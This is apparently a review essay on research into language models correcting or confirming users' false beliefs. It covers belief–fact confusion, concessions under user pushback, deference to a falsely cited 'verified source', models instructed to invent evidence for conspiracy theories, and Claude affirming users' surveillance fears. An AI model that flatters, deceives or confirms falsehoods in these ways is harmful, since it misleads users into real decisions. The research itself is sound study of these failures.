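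Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) describes a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in which James Zou and colleagues put 13,000 questions to 24 models. When a user stated a belief in the first person, models released since May 2024 were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge that the user held it if it was false than if it was true, and tended to correct the fact instead. When the belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that...", the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6 per cent. The models could evidently tell a belief from a fact, but much less reliably when the belief was the user's own.

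The way a user words a belief greatly affects how accurately models answer questions about it. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) used 1,000 statements, half of them false, in questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The models could answer yes, no or undeterminable, and the right answer was always yes. Across ten open models, accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false statements than for true ones. The gap grew to 50 points when "I vaguely remember" replaced "I believe". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements, perhaps because a user who doubts a falsehood is right.

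Nguyen and Salim think the models confuse being asked whether the user believes a statement with being asked whether it is true. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43 per cent of the passages mainly checked the fact. When the statement was false, those passages led to the right answer a quarter of the time, compared with three-quarters for the rest. For four common ways of stating a belief, accuracy on false statements was normally 48 per cent, but it rose to 81 per cent when the prompt forbade fact-checking and dropped to 37 per cent when the prompt required it.

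Nguyen and Salim warn that an instruction that stops needless fact-checking could also suppress corrections that users need, though they didn't measure how many. In the Cancer-Myth study, instructing a model to look out for false assumptions led it to find them in questions that had none. Together, these suggest that a blanket instruction to fix one failure risks causing the other.

The test also makes acknowledgement and correction look more opposed than they are, because none of its three permitted answers combines them, as "Yes, you do, although it isn't true" would. An assistant could put addiction on the man's list of worries and add underneath that these tablets aren't known to cause it. This would satisfy a defender of correction, and someone who favours deference could hardly object, because the list still records what the man thinks.

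### When the user or a source disagrees

A user who receives a correction may dispute it. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how 14 models responded when a simulated user disputed their answers. The user made remarks such as "That's completely false" but gave no new evidence. Another AI model classified the models' 32,340 replies.

The models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of replies, softened it in 18 per cent and dropped it in 15 per cent. They almost never replaced it with a different claim. GPT-5.2 dropped less than 1 per cent of its claims, while a small DeepSeek model dropped 40 per cent. These figures are rough, since the AI classifier and a human often disagreed about how far a claim had changed. Alnasser and colleagues didn't report how many of the dropped claims were true, so the rates don't show how often a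 model dropped a correct one.

The model often sounded as if it were conceding when it had not changed its claim. In 85 per cent of replies, it validated the user, for instance by apologising or praising the objection. It apologised outright in a third of replies, and in most of those it kept its claim unchanged. If the traveller with the homeopathic malaria pills objected and read "You're right, I'm sorry" above the same warning, she could easily think the assistant had withdrawn the warning. "I can see why you trust them, but they won't protect you" is just as polite and much harder to misread.

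When users disputed health advice, the models referred them to a doctor or another authority in 57 per cent of replies, compared with 6 per cent for factual questions on all subjects. A referral is often sensible, and it leaves the decision with the user. But it doesn't address the user's objection to the advice, and it may have little effect on someone who distrusts doctors.

Sources as well as users can sway models' answers. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a short note to trivia questions that attributed a wrong answer to "the verified source". In seven of the eight models tested, all but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned between 45 and 88 per cent of the answers that the model otherwise got right. In most of the models, the same wrong answer had less effect when it came from a user claiming to be an expert.

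Kumar and Chopra then identified patterns of internal activity associated with each kind of deference in three of the models. Removing the pattern for sources cut agreement with a wrong source by 65 to 80 percentage points, but had a much smaller effect on agreement with a wrong user. Removing the pattern for users did the reverse. A developer could therefore train an assistant not to flatter its users and still end up with one that defers to any page that sounds official. For an assistant that looks up vaccines on the CDC's website, deference to sources may matter more. It is also a problem for the middle view, because an assistant that treats "verified" as a sign of settled fact will correct users who are right.

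Kumar and Chopra cite research by Joswin and colleagues that found a similar pattern with medical questions. Models lost more accuracy when a wrong suggestion came from a source with more professional authority. A patient who writes "my consultant says" may therefore be less likely to get a mistake corrected than one who writes "I read somewhere", even though the patient may have misheard the consultant.

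Models stand by correct answers more often when instructed to. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had a simulated user repeatedly challenge OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on its answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The model's final accuracy was 59.6 per cent with no special instructions, 81.9 per cent when it was told to put accuracy above agreement, and 8.7 per cent when it was told to put agreement first. Developers therefore have some control over how firmly an assistant stands by a correction.

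### Dialogues about conspiracy theories

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported two experiments in which Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with an AI model that argued against it. Their belief in it fell by about 0.8 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, far more than corrections of conspiracy theories usually achieve. Psychologists had long doubted that facts could do much to change strongly held beliefs.

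It wasn't clear why. People might have found the evidence convincing, trusted the AI because it seemed neutral, or responded to a patient and friendly conversation. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations by removing one possible cause at a time. In the first of two new experiments, 1,290 believers rated their confidence in their theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

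| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 points |
| Told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 points |
| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 points |
| Told people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 points |

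Only removing facts and arguments clearly weakened the effect. The groups were too small to detect modest differences among the other versions, so the table does not establish that short replies work better than long ones.

In the second experiment, with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 points after a single message tailored to the person's reasons, and 1.4 points after a chat about something unrelated. The researchers estimate that the single message had about 79 per cent of the full conversation's effect. People who distrusted AI changed their minds less, but still substantially. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to theories about events that are still developing.

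These results support having an assistant correct people without pressing them. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that aimed only to inform did about as well as one that aimed to persuade, which suggests that corrections can still work under OpenAI's October 2025 rule against trying to persuade users. Repeated argument also added little, which supports giving the facts once and then stopping.

Even the "short" conversations averaged 588 words from the AI, so the experiment did not test the kind of single-sentence correction that would suit the Melbourne traveller. Most people also still held their belief, though less strongly. In the second experiment, 23 per cent of those who began on the "true" side of the scale had crossed to the "false" side after the full conversation. Few people rely on a conspiracy theory to reach a practical goal. Someone who learns that it is winter in Melbourne has less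 to give up, and would probably change her mind more easily.

### The same method with false claims

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI is better at leading people towards the truth than away from it, as one might hope if facts are what persuade people. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers told a model to argue for or against it. Another AI system fact-checked the theories and rated about nine in ten as false.

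| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points |

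The last three models were allowed to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 was too, but it mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theories, so belief in them fell by 14 points even among people it was supposed to convince.

People couldn't easily tell when a model was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the model's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found a similar result with quiz questions. People adopted the assistant's answer at least as often when it argued for a false answer as when it argued for a true one. By the end, they were about as accurate as if they had guessed between two answers, but far more confident.

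Users in these experiments didn't accept good corrections more readily than bad ones. If they had, the earlier calculation of when a correction is worthwhile would allow an assistant to speak up on weaker evidence. An honest assistant that makes a mistake may be less convincing than one that invents evidence, and the third row of the table gives some support for this. But GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points when limited to accurate arguments. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute this to how it selected and arranged true statements to suggest a false conclusion, as Joshi's Mustard did when he left out the sighting of Scarlett.

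After the version of GPT-4o without safeguards had promoted a theory, a second conversation corrected the false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. So a user misled by one assistant can recover if somebody notices and tells them.

### From changed beliefs to changed choices

A user who accepts that her herbs don't work may still take them. Ivan would, because he wants to stay out of hospital, and others might out of habit or because they have already paid. So researchers have to look at what people do to find out whether correction helps them reach their goals.

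In the last of their four studies, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion who said they would probably share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who said they would probably share one opposing it rose by 22. Models that argued for a theory had much less effect on sharing intentions, even when they changed beliefs just as much. Nobody published a post, so the study measured only what people intended to do.

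Two other studies measured real actions, though they tested persuasion, not correcting mistakes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more, on average, than those who had talked to professional canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than ten percentage points.

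The petition study also found that the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. Learning new information was associated with a change of attitude, but not with signing. So we can't safely infer a change in behaviour from a change in belief. If a developer judged an assistant only by what users did next, the assistant might learn to change what users do without informing them, which would be closer to overriding Fred's choice of box than to correcting his belief.

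None of these experiments corrected people's false beliefs about how to reach their own goals and then tracked what they did. The closest is perhaps a study by Bo and colleagues, which Naveed and Fain cite as finding that flattering assistance on a technical task could keep people from correcting their misconceptions. A fuller trial might recruit people planning to repay debts or buy supplements, including some with false beliefs and some who merely have unusual preferences. An assistant would help some of them without comment, correct others in a sentence, and give the rest a full explanation. Months later, the researchers would ask whether each person had reached the goal and whether they were glad of what the assistant had said. The second question would help the researchers apply Rosati's standard of what people would endorse on reflection. The trial would also measure how often people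 like Ivan gave up a choice that suited them because of a correction.

### Whether people approve of correcting others

*Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) comes close to testing the public's view of the petrol case. In two experiments, more than 14,000 Americans were told about a person choosing between a certain $4 and a gamble with an equal chance of $10 or nothing. They knew that the person preferred the gamble only because of a mistake about the odds, and would otherwise have taken the $4. They could decide whether to intervene in the choice, which involved real money.

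When participants could tell the person the true odds, about 85 per cent did. When they could intervene only by removing the gamble and handing over the $4, about a third did. Whether the person had miscalculated or received wrong information made little difference. It seems most people would tell a mistaken person the facts and let them choose.

Participants had different reasons for leaving the choice alone. From the second experiment, Bartling and colleagues estimate that 34 per cent wanted the person to have the better option but wouldn't take away their choice to make that happen, and that another 53 per cent cared only about how well the person would do. About a third of that second group thought the gamble was better for the person, whatever the person preferred. They had no reason to remove it, so leaving it available could look like respect for the person's choice even when it wasn't.

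Participants knew for certain what the odds were and what the person would want if informed. An assistant has to guess at both, which makes overriding a choice even harder to defend. Participants were also considering how to help someone else, and they may feel differently when the mistake is their own.

### How people rate assistants that disagree with them

Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI. People's ratings after using an assistant are less consistent with this. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed personal conflicts with an assistant and rated the quality of flattering replies 9 per cent higher than that of replies that took their side less readily.

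Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One put accuracy first, two differed in how much they flattered users, and the default had no special instructions. In one study, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week, and in another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the default. Extra flattery didn't raise ratings above the default's, which already agreed with users' stated views 72 per cent of the time in one set of tests. No version changed people's opinions more often than the others or led to better emails.

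This is evidence that an assistant may be less popular if it disagrees with users. It is weaker evidence that people dislike having factual mistakes corrected, because whether a four-day week should be standard isn't a question of fact. People may well feel less respected when told that their opinion is poorly argued than when told that June is a winter month. Naveed and Fain also told the accuracy-first version to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, so its persistence may have caused part of the annoyance.

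Low ratings also don't settle what an assistant should do. Someone who favours deference can cite them as a sign that people find correction intrusive, but a defender of correction can reply that people rate a conversation before they know whether their plan will work. Before his first sip, the petrol drinker would probably think well of a barman who let him go on believing his drink was gin.

### Real conversations with Claude

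Laboratory studies can't show how often assistants confirm false beliefs in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. AI models read and classified the conversations so that the researchers never saw what individual users had written. In a check against human judgements, more than 95 per cent of the models' ratings were within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale.

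The classifiers looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality. The mildest level included failing to correct a small factual error. The most severe, which included confirming a delusion or supplying invented information, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the user showed signs of having actually come to hold a distorted belief. Some of these users had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money. The true figure is probably higher, because people don't always come back to tell the assistant what they did.

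Most often in these conversations, a user proposed an idea, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on the agreement. Claude rarely made things up. In one group of conversations, users suspected that colleagues, relatives or government agencies were watching them, and Claude called ordinary coincidences proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Taylor and Groll argue for deferring to people's decisions, but neither gives a reason to tell people that their mistaken beliefs are true.

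Claude also couldn't always have corrected users by giving them the facts. These distortions were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling, and Claude couldn't know, for example, whether a user's colleague was plotting against her. It could have said that it didn't know, suggested more ordinary explanations, and asked whether someone she trusted saw things the same way. The second most common fault was unwarranted precision about things nobody could know, and the remedy is also to admit uncertainty.

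When users rated conversations, they gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that developers might use to score answers during training, built to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It too sometimes scored the riskier answer higher. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and the researchers accept that some may want to defer. Still, a developer who trains an assistant to earn such ratings may teach it to confirm what users already think.

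Later regret might be a better signal, but it is hard to collect. Some users who had sent a message drafted by Claude came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Most users who had adopted a distorted belief expressed no regret, since they still believed it. A developer could ask users for a second rating after a few weeks, when a plan had worked or failed. If a user had bought useless supplements, the second rating would reflect the mistake only if he had discovered that they didn't work.
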